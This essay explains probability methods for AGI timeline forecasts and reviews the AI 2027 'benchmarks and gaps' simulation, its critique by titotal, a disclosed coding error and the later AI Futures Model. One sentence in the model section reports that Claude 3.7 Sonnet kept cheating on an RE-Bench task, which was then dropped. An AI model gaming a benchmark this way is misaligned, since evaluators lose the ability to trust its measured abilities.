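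An easier check is to show the forecaster the fitted curve. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), an expert estimated how long he would take to translate pages of a book into Arabic. When he saw what the fitted curve implied for the fifth-quickest page in a hundred, he thought the times were too long and changed his answers until the curve looked right. The respondents in Adamczewski's survey never saw their curves. Khoja could settle much of the uncertainty in the table above by saying whether he'd put 4% or 12% on arrival by the end of 2026.

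### A chance of "never"

All three fitted curves eventually reach 100%. This makes sense for fuel pumps, which all fail sooner or later, but AGI might never arrive. If $q$ is the probability of never and $G(t)$ is the distribution of dates given that AGI does arrive, then

$$F(t) = (1-q)\,G(t).$$

Suppose Khoja gave a 10% chance that AGI never arrives and kept his two dates. Then $G$ would have to reach 0.5/0.9, or 56%, by the end of 2028 and 0.8/0.9, or 89%, by the end of 2030. A lognormal can fit both values, but $F$ would approach 90% without reaching it, so the forecast would have no 90% quantile. The change is abrupt, because the lognormal's 90% quantile is still the middle of 2034 with a 9% chance of never. With a 5% chance it is December 2032, only five months later than with no chance of never.

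It also matters whether the stated dates already account for the chance that AGI never arrives. If Khoja's percentages described only the futures in which AGI arrives, a 10% chance that it never does would reduce them from 50% and 80% to 45% and 72% overall. His median would move to April 2029 and his 80% quantile to April 2032.

Surveys can let respondents say that human-level AI may never arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence (2025)* reports an older survey that asked AI experts for the years by which human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For each probability, they could tick a box for "never". A respondent who sees a 15% chance of never should name years for 10% and 50% and tick the box for 90%.

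*what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* also points out that any probability of AGI never arriving makes the mean arrival date infinite or undefined, and guesses that most people who give a single number mean the median. Even when AGI is certain to arrive, the mode, median and mean can differ. Khoja's lognormal peaks in February 2028, has its median at the end of 2028 and its mean in July 2029.

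### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, the chance of arrival per unit of time if it hasn't happened yet, is another way to describe a distribution. If $f(t)$ is the slope of $F(t)$, then

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

NIST compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant, though it may change the next. IEEE's *Hazard Function* explains that the hazard rate at all times determines the whole distribution, because the chance of no arrival by time $t$ is $e^{-H(t)}$, where $H(t)$ is the hazard rate integrated from the start to $t$.

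Khoja puts 30% on arrival in 2029 or 2030 and 50% on no arrival before then. If the threshold hasn't been reached by the end of 2028, his chance for the next two years is therefore 0.3/0.5, or 60%. To turn this into a yearly rate, suppose the hazard rate is constant within each period. Then

$$h_1 = \frac{-\ln 0.5}{3.19} \approx 0.22, \qquad h_2 = \frac{-\ln 0.4}{2} \approx 0.46$$

per year. These correspond to about a 20% chance of arrival in each of the early years and 37% in each of the later two, given no arrival before. With a constant rate of 0.22 throughout, the 80% quantile would be March 2033 instead of the end of 2030. Khoja's dates therefore imply that the rate roughly doubles, which is plausible if several gaps have to close and few of them can close in the first year or two.

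The fitted hazard rates are similar in October 2030, five years after the forecast, at 0.47 a year for the lognormal and 0.52 for the Weibull. By October 2035, however, the lognormal's rate has fallen to 0.41, while the Weibull's has risen to 0.87. So with the Weibull, AGI would look more imminent after ten years without it than at any earlier point. Todd expects the annual chance to drop after a long wait, which fits the lognormal better. A forecaster unsure which curve to choose may find it easier to judge whether a long wait would make arrival in the following year more or less likely.

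Kokotajlo's forecast has a hazard rate that rises and then falls. Forethought divides his distribution into US presidential terms, with 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the third and 24% on everything later. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the current term, the chance that it arrives in the next is 0.35/0.72, or 49%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of the next term either, the chance for the third is 0.13/0.37, or 35%. The hazard rates for the three terms are about 0.12, 0.17 and 0.11 per year.

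A forecaster's hazard rate can fall even if nothing in the world is slowing down. Suppose she thinks the true rate is constant but doesn't know whether it is 0.5 or 0.05 a year, and gives each an even chance. Her hazard rate starts at the average, 0.275. If AGI hasn't arrived after five years, the high rate has become unlikely, because AGI would probably have arrived by then at that rate, and her hazard rate is about 0.09.

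The same ambiguity has caused a dispute about AI agents. Ord suggested that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute of a task, but dropped the idea after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found shape parameters below 1, which mean that the hazard rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that averaging over tasks of differing difficulty would produce the same pattern even if each task had a constant hazard rate. The problem is worse for AGI because there will be at most one arrival to observe.

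### Gaps that researchers work on in parallel

If companies work on all the gaps at once, AGI arrives when the last one closes. With $T_1, \dots, T_n$ for the closing dates,

$$T = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n),$$

and the chance of arrival by $t$ is the chance that every gap has closed by $t$. For independent gaps the probabilities multiply:

$$F(t) = F_1(t)\,F_2(t)\cdots F_n(t).$$

Engineers use the same rule for a computer with two processors that both have to work.

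If the gaps are fully dependent, the easier ones always close before the harder ones, and the chance for all of them is just the chance for the least likely. This is the highest possible value. The lowest occurs when failures overlap as little as possible, so that each gap's chance of staying open subtracts in full. Together these limits are the Fréchet bounds, which hold whatever the dependence:

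$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_i F_i(t) - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; F(t) \;\le\; \min_i F_i(t).$$

If each of seven gaps has a 90% chance of closing, the lower bound is 6.3 − 6 = 0.3, or 30%. The table also includes a case where six gaps are nearly certain to close and one is doubtful.

| Chance that each gap closes in time | Lowest possible | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven at 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
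| Six at 95%, one at 60% | 30% | 44% | 60% |

Dependence matters much less in the second case. The doubtful gap caps the total at 60%, and assuming independence lowers it by only another 16 points, compared with 42 when all the gaps are at 90%. The second case is closer to how Khoja and Hiscott describe the problem, with memory storage as the one gap that needs a breakthrough. Better evidence would help most on the doubtful gap. Raising its probability from 60% to 90% increases the independent total from 44% to 66%, while making one of the other six certain increases it only to 46%.

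If Khoja's seven gaps were independent and equally hard, each would need about a 91% chance of closing by the end of 2028 and 97% by the end of 2030 to produce his dates. Even an optimistic 80% chance for each gap would give only a 21% chance that all seven close.

In practice the gaps are probably positively dependent, for two reasons. Some share a cause. Khoja and Hiscott blame most of the reasoning shortfall on poor vision, and visual working memory presumably depends on vision too. If these three gaps always close together, seven gaps at 90% behave like five, and the independent total rises from 48% to 59%. All the gaps also depend on the general pace of AI progress. Suppose there's an 80% chance that progress is fast, in which case each gap has a 98% chance of closing in time, and a 20% chance that it's slow, in which case each has 58%. Each gap still has a 90% chance overall. If the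 gaps are independent once the pace is known, the chance that all seven close is

$$0.8 \times 0.98^7 + 0.2 \times 0.58^7 \approx 70\%.$$

Negative dependence is also possible. Companies have limited computing power and staff, so a push on memory might delay work on audio. But this seems unlikely to outweigh the pace of progress, and I wouldn't take totals near the 30% bound very seriously.

### Gaps that close in sequence

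Some work can't start until other work is finished. A company can't make a new memory system fast and cheap before it has one that works. When each gap opens for work only after the previous one closes, the durations add up:

$$T = D_1 + D_2 + \cdots + D_n.$$

The mean total duration is always the sum of the mean durations, but medians don't add this way. Research project durations tend to be skewed, since a six-month project can overrun by two years but can't finish two years early. With several independent projects, at least one long overrun becomes likely, so the median total is typically longer than the sum of the medians.

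Suppose there are seven gaps, and the time to close each has an exponential distribution (a constant hazard rate) with a median of six months. The medians add up to 42 months. If the gaps are independent, the median of the total is about 58 months, so adding the medians underestimates it by more than a year. The next table compares this with the other ways of combining the same seven gaps.

| Seven gaps with a six-month median | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
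|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel, fully dependent | 1 month | 6 months | 20 months |
| In parallel, independent | 11 months | 20 months | 36 months |
| In sequence, fully dependent | 6 months | 42 months | 140 months |
| In sequence, independent | 34 months | 58 months | 91 months |

Someone who says that each remaining problem is "about six months of work" could therefore have a median anywhere from six months to almost five years. When the gaps must be closed in sequence, dependence between them makes the median earlier but the range much wider, because delays tend to occur together instead of partly cancelling out. If the delays are fully dependent, every quantile of the total is the sum of the matching quantiles for the individual gaps, and this is the only case in which it is right to add up the medians.

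Exact formulas like these exist only for simple cases. A realistic forecast might have some gaps in parallel, others in sequence, different curves for each, and a chance of never. Forecasters handle this with Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw a random duration for each gap from its distribution.
2. Combine the durations, taking the latest date where work runs in parallel and adding where it runs in sequence.
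3. Record the arrival date, or "never" if some gap doesn't close.

After 10,000 runs, the share of runs with arrival by the end of 2028 estimates the probability of arrival by then, and the 5,000th-earliest arrival date estimates the median. For a probability near 50%, the standard error from random sampling is only $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/10{,}000}$, or half a percentage point. More runs reduce this error but don't correct a wrong distribution or add a gap missing from the list.

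Independent draws would leave out the shared pace of progress. To include it, the computer draws one number $Z_0$ from a standard bell curve for the whole run and another, $\varepsilon_i$, for each gap, and mixes them:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i.$$

It then finds what share of the bell curve lies below $Z_i$ and takes the same quantile of the gap's distribution. With $\rho = 0$ the gaps are independent, and with $\rho = 1$ they are fully dependent. For example, suppose $\rho = 0.5$, and a slow run has $Z_0 = 1$ while one gap goes better than average, with $\varepsilon_i = -0.4$. Then $Z_i$ is 0.42, and 66% of the bell curve lies below it, so a gap with a six-month median takes 9.4 months. The same $Z_0$ lengthens every other gap in that run.

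In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use positively correlated draws in their simulation for the AI 2027 scenario because they think the difficulties of the gaps are probably correlated. The correlation $\rho$ is a judgement, and few people have good intuitions about it, so it makes sense to run the simulation with several values and see how far the dates move.

### A breakthrough as a random event

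Incremental work has a rough schedule, but a breakthrough may come next month or in ten years. A simple model treats breakthroughs as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random with a constant average rate $\lambda$, regardless of how long it has been since the last one. Auburn University's notes on reliability engineering use this model for chance failures, as opposed to failures from ageing. The waiting time for the first event is exponential, so the chance of at least one breakthrough within $t$ years is

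$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of one within 3.19 years is $1 - e^{-0.957}$, or about 62%. Khoja's median implies a similar chance, 63%, for the memory breakthrough if the other gaps have an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2028 and are independent of it.

The same rate doesn't fit his later date, though. It gives only a 79% chance of the breakthrough by the end of 2030. AGI can't be more likely than a breakthrough it requires, so no assumption about the other gaps or their dependence can get the total to 80%. A constant rate would have to be at least 0.31, even if the other gaps were certain to close by then. A rising rate fits more easily. If it starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 30% annually, perhaps because companies assign more researchers, the chance of a breakthrough is 63% by the end of 2028 and 89% by the end of 2030. Khoja's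 dates then follow if the other gaps have a 79% chance of closing by the first date and 90% by the second. These judgements would justify his forecast, but so would many others, and he may hold none of them.

The model also leaves out the time a company would need to turn a new idea into a released product. If that took one year, the breakthrough would have to come within 2.19 years for a release by the end of 2028. At a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of a breakthrough in time would fall from 62% to 48%.

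The spread of the dates depends on how large the breakthroughs are. With a single breakthrough at a rate of 0.3 a year, the mean wait is 3.3 years and the 80% interval runs from about four months to 7.7 years. If progress needs ten smaller advances in sequence, at a rate of 3 a year, the mean is the same but the interval narrows to between 2.1 and 4.7 years. (The waiting time for several Poisson events has an Erlang distribution, which LessWrong users also suggested for AGI dates.) *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model where AI progress speeds itself up. When progress consists of many tiny ideas, takeoff comes after almost exactly 16.65 months. When it consists of a few large ideas, the dates spread out, with a long tail of late dates and 14–20% of the probability within the first year. These numbers illustrate the theory and aren't forecasts, but they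 suggest that a forecaster who thinks one breakthrough is missing should have a wider distribution than one who expects steady engineering to be enough.

### Where a rate could come from

The formula needs a rate, and 0.3 a year is hard to justify. One could estimate it by counting past breakthroughs. Three in ten years would give 0.3, but three events are a very small sample. A standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.06 to 0.88 a year, so the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2028 could be anywhere from 18% to 94%. The count also depends on which past advances qualify as "standard breakthroughs", and most of them won't have been about memory. If the whole field produces one a year and each has a 30% chance of solving memory storage, the relevant rate is 0.3, but the 30% is another guess.

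Counting past occurrences doesn't work for something that has never happened. Tom Davidson developed an approach to this problem for the foundation Open Philanthropy and applied it to AGI as a whole. The forecaster chooses when serious efforts began (Davidson mainly uses 1956), what counts as one attempt (such as a calendar year or a doubling of computing power), and how likely the first attempt was to succeed. Each failed attempt then lowers the estimate for the next. In Davidson's preferred version, if the first year's chance is 1 in $X$, the chance of success within the first $X$ years is about 50%. A simple rule with this property gives the next year a chance of $1/(X+n)$ after $n$ failed years.

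The method could give a much lower rate than 0.3 for memory storage. If serious work began ten years ago with a 1 in 10 chance of success in the first year, the chance for next year would now be 1 in 20. The chance over the next three years would be 14%, compared with 59% at a rate of 0.3. If each doubling of computing power counted as an attempt, rather than each year, the next three years would contain more attempts and the chance could be higher. The chance assigned to the first attempt is the hardest choice to defend, and the result is quite sensitive to it.

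The remaining option is to ask researchers who work on the problem. If an expert's median wait for the breakthrough is 2.3 years and she thinks the rate is constant, her rate is $\ln 2 / 2.3 \approx 0.3$ per year. She can check whether she thinks the rate is constant by considering how much longer she would expect to wait after five years of failure. If her median would still be another 2.3 years, the Poisson model describes her beliefs. If she would start to suspect that the problem was much harder than she had thought, her hazard rate falls with time and the model gives too little weight to late dates.

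## Simulation models that add up the time to close each gap

Unlike Khoja and Hiscott, Lifland and Jurkovic published the rule they used to turn their judgements into dates. They released it with the computer code in April 2025 to support AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The simpler of their two models extends METR's time-horizon trend. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the day an AI masters an existing benchmark, lists the abilities it would still lack, and adds up the time needed to supply each one. Lifland gave the second model considerably more weight because it deals with the gaps explicitly.

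Both models estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive, rather than AGI. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the AI to decide which experiments are worth running. The estimates are for the leading company's internal AI systems and assume no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown.

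### The steps of the model

The starting benchmark is RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the benchmark at the time, kept cheating on it. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. The list of gaps begins at a score of 1.5, roughly what Lifland and Jurkovic think the best human would average.

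The simulation repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a date on which an AI reaches 1.5.
2. Draw a size for each of seven gaps, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.
3. Add the seven sizes.
4. Convert the total into calendar time, with progress speeding up as AI helps more with research.
5. Subtract the lead that companies' internal models have over public ones, typically about a month.

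Adding the sizes makes sense because each milestone includes all the earlier ones. The third, for example, requires everything in the second plus the ability to work without ready-made tests. The gaps therefore close in sequence by definition, and each number covers only the work left after the earlier gaps close. Lifland estimated just 1.4 months for the parallel-projects gap because he thought an AI that could handle huge codebases would already have most of the necessary skills.

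The table gives each forecaster's median in months at the 2024 pace, with the 80% interval in brackets. The third column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap (what the AI can do once it closes) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests) | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
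| Engineering complexity (the same, in codebases of over 500,000 lines) | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops (the same, from a vague description and without tests) | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects (the same, across several connected codebases) | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation (the same, on an AI company's own projects) | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
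| Cost and speed (the same, with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster) | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps (anything else a superhuman coder needs) | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Sum of medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

For every gap except the first, the model fits a lognormal curve to the interval. The draws have a correlation of 0.7. Because the durations are skewed, the median total is higher than the sum in the last row. The total would be about six months if all of Lifland's gaps came out at the low end of their intervals, and almost 25 years if they all came out at the high end.

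Lifland's ranges imply that closing the first gap requires an AI's time horizon to grow from about 2.7 hours, when it masters RE-Bench, to about 90 hours, when it reaches the first milestone. At three months per doubling, the five doublings required would take 15 months. The simulated median is 18 months because the model also allows for doublings that get faster or slower.

FutureSearch's total is 42 months longer than Jurkovic's. Feedback loops account for 15 of these months and the catch-all last gap for 12. The three estimates are closest on the time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for this gap and for cost and speed than for the others, so the forecasters mostly disagree where they had little data. The published reasons for FutureSearch's estimate of the last gap also repeat those for its estimate of feedback loops, so it is unclear whether the 14.7 months for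 the last gap cover something new or count the same concern twice.

### Three estimates of one gap

The feedback-loops gap illustrates how the forecasters arrived at such numbers. An agent working on RE-Bench can check its score at any time, but an engineer with a vaguely described project can't.

Lifland first guessed that an AI without repeated scored attempts would be 1 to 18 months behind one that has them. He thought this covered 5–50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, which means multiplying by 2 to 20. (His notes have 10 instead of 20, but only 20 fits both the 5% and his result.) He then multiplied by 10–50%, because an AI that can manage massive coding projects must already cope with a lot of poor feedback. OpenAI's o3-mini combined the three ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months. If each range is the 80% interval of an independent lognormal, the median is

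$$\sqrt{1 \times 18}\;\times\;\sqrt{2 \times 20}\;\times\;\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} \;\approx\; 6.0 \text{ months}.$$

The arithmetic is right, but all three ranges are guesses.

Jurkovic estimated that repeated attempts are worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench and make up about a third of the gap, which puts the whole gap at 12 to 24 months. He expected the earlier milestones to have closed half of that, leaving 6 to 12. As a check, he compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones. On tasks longer than an hour, AI reached a given success rate on the messy ones about seven months later. But his final median is only three months, because he set the bottom of his interval at half a month in case training on easily checked tasks generalises well. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, so a lower end of two months would have doubled his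 median to six.

FutureSearch gave reasons for its estimate but no calculation. In the RE-Bench data, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts 3.4 times, which suggests that the agents depended heavily on the feedback. FutureSearch also expected an AI to need memory to keep track of what dozens of people in an organisation want as their goals change. Its median of 18.3 months doesn't match its interval of 1.7 to 58 months, because a lognormal with that interval has a median of 9.9 months. Most of its estimates for other gaps have the same problem. If the simulation used only the intervals, as the write-up describes, the medians it used for FutureSearch's last six gaps totalled 46 months rather than 62.

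### From months of progress to calendar dates

The gap sizes are based on the 2024 pace of progress, but AI that can write most of a company's code should speed up AI research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. Both assumed that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from growth in computing power, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. Under Lifland's estimate, overall AI progress would therefore be 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

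The multiplier rises gradually as the gaps close. If $p$ is the share of the total gap closed so far, and the multiplier starts at $v_0$ and ends at $v_1$, the intended formula was

$$v(p) = 1 + (v_0 - 1)\left(\frac{v_1 - 1}{v_0 - 1}\right)^{p}.$$

With $v_0 = 1.1$ and $v_1 = 8.5$, the multiplier is 1.87 at the halfway point, and overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024. On this schedule, 42.5 months of work would take about 28 calendar months. The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and slows the growth in the number of human researchers, so runs that haven't finished by then take longer.

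Lifland's resulting median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2044, and FutureSearch's was 2032, with an interval from 2026 to after 2050. Six months later, FutureSearch (2025) described its forecast as about three times longer than the other forecasters'. In all three distributions, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, and it is also when the superhuman coder arrives in the AI 2027 scenario. The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has such a long tail of late dates.

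### A physicist's objections

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both models after reading the code. Many of the objections concern the gap model.

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and reported that it reaches 1.5 in 2026. But the simulation code used dates that each forecaster had chosen, not this curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising.

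This is a fair complaint about presentation, since readers could easily think that the first step was based on a measured trend, although the write-up did list the chosen intervals, as titotal later acknowledged. It matters less for the result, because Lifland's interval has its median in late 2026, and using the fitted curve would have moved his start by only a few months. The free fit is also hard to believe because, as Lifland pointed out in his reply, reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0.

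The second objection is that the model's inputs include the time horizon, its doubling time and the research speed-up on the day an AI masters RE-Bench. Nobody can measure these in advance, so the forecasters guessed them. They put the doubling time at about three months by then, down from 4.5 months in early 2025, partly because the trend might be accelerating. They used the lower figure even in runs that assume a steady trend, where the doubling time shouldn't change. titotal asked why the model didn't start from the current time horizon.

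Third, nobody can validate the gap sizes, because they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Lifland and Jurkovic define each gap by a milestone that someone could test in principle, but they concede that no benchmark for these milestones exists. This objection is the hardest to answer, since the six gaps after the time horizon make up more than half of Lifland's total.

Finally, titotal showed that very different curves fit METR's data about equally well. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only

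$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simpler model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

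This is a serious problem for the simpler model but a minor one for the gap model, which uses the trend for only about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a steady pace, or about 12 if each is 10% faster than the one before. The research speed-ups affect the gap model much more. When titotal switched them off in Lifland's version, the median forecast became about four years later.

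### What Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent the model's typical output. They stopped arguing that progress is accelerating because companies now release models sooner after training them, after titotal showed that earlier releases would make the underlying trend look faster than it is. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't be in the model, because it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon research.

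They didn't accept that a forecast should leave out what nobody can measure. Feedback loops and research speed-ups probably affect the date a great deal, and omitting them amounts to assuming they have no effect. Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and said its revised version still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. On the nanosecond test, he argued that a forecaster who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assign a lower probability to acceleration at that point. That seems right, but it means forecasters can't safely change one input without rethinking others.

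A simpler model would also involve guesswork, because someone still has to judge what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. titotal calculated that METR's trend, extended without acceleration, would reach Jurkovic's estimate of that horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly could.

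### A revision and a coding error

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, moving his median from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change on the gap model's median:

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 8 months later |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 4 months later |
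| New forecast of growth in computing power | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much of progress comes from software | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink | 1 month later |
| Acceleration more likely at long time horizons | 1 month earlier |
| Software's share of progress raised from 50% to 55% | 3 months earlier |

The effects add up to 13 months instead of 15 because each comes from a separate batch of 5,000 runs, with random error of a month or two. None of the changes altered Lifland's estimates for the six gaps after the time horizon. Most of the delay came from assumptions about how fast research proceeds, which would affect the date regardless of which missing capabilities were on the list.

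In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that their code hadn't used the formula they intended for the research speed-up. It omitted the steps that subtract 1 and add it back, so it calculated

$$v(p) = v_0\left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^{p}.$$

With the same example values, the multiplier at the halfway point becomes 3.06 instead of 1.87, and 42.5 months of work takes about 22 calendar months instead of 28. In the full simulation, the error made Lifland and Jurkovic's median about nine months too early. For comparison, Lifland's largest gap after the time horizon had a median of 6.9 months.

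titotal had come close to finding the error. Running the speed-up formula backwards in time, he found that it made AI progress in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The faulty formula produces this discrepancy because it falls below 1 for past dates, which the intended one can't do. In his reply, Lifland said they hadn't had the chance to look deeply into this part of the critique.

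Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Two corrected calculations would have given him 0.7 and 1.9 years instead of his published median of 6.9 months.

### What the calculation adds to the guesses

If the code is right, the simulation correctly works out what the forecasters' guesses imply, but it adds no evidence about the gaps beyond those guesses. Few people could add seven skewed and correlated durations in their heads while allowing for a changing pace of research. The result can surprise even the people who supplied the inputs. Kokotajlo moved his own date back to 2028, and Lifland says this was in significant part because of the model.

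It also lets other people see where they disagree. A reader who finds FutureSearch's 18 months for feedback loops too pessimistic can change that number and see how much earlier the forecast date becomes. The same openness allowed titotal to discover that the RE-Bench curve was unused. However, every added step is another chance to make a mistake that someone guessing a date would avoid, such as a nine-month error from forgetting to subtract 1.

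### From a list of gaps to a single anchor

The group behind these forecasts, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced both models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The new model forecasts when the Automated Coder, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder, will arrive. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an AI would need, rather than a list of gaps to close, and the model calculates how much "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach that horizon.

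Two practical reasons probably favoured this change. The list began at a score on RE-Bench, and Lifland had already conceded that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. METR also keeps measuring the time horizon of new models, whereas nobody was measuring the later gaps. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues could use new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to shorten their estimated doubling times. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

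The simpler model of 2025 still covers much of the list of gaps, but in a single number, the required time horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, mainly because those tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback and the people METR timed weren't the best experts. That 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his 4.5-month doubling time. His 80% interval for the required horizon on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years, a difference of almost 14 doublings, or more than five years of progress at the same rate.

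In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called the method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". Forecasters don't know which horizon an Automated Coder needs, and they strongly disagree about whether the trend should accelerate, an assumption that can change the predicted date enormously. The August version therefore adds coding uplift and revenue as other ways to set the requirement.

#### Coding uplift

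Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecast extends the trend in uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every $D$ months, the time until the Automated Coder is

$$t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right).$$

The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings, which would take about 21 months and give a date in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

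| Input | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |

The required uplift has little effect on the forecast date. The main uncertainty is the current uplift, which researchers can study. This is an improvement on forecasts based on the time horizon, where the biggest unknown was the required horizon. But the evidence on current uplift is poor so far. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. Based on these two sources alone, the date could be anywhere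 from September 2027 to April 2030.

The doubling time also comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The two survey figures aren't quite comparable, since the first is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the trend was slower.

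#### Revenue and the combined forecast

The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses a company's annual revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, and the model converts that guess into a score on the index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The group expects growth to slow soon and uses a current rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

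Each forecaster weights the three methods, with uplift weighted most heavily, and the model mixes the results. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said the methods reached these dates independently, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and the same model of research progress turns each requirement into a date. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

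If Naam is right about real research work, the time-horizon method gives dates that are too early. He reports that the length of tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, and he attributes this to the messiness of real work. This messiness is close to the feedback-loops gap of 2025, which the AI Futures Model no longer estimates separately. Coding uplift avoids part of this problem because it measures how much AI helps engineers with their actual work.

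#### The fastest feasible pace

The August forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government action to slow it down. Earlier versions were unclear about this, because the supporting documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for such slowdowns, while some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Differences between the older and newer medians may therefore partly reflect a change in this assumption.

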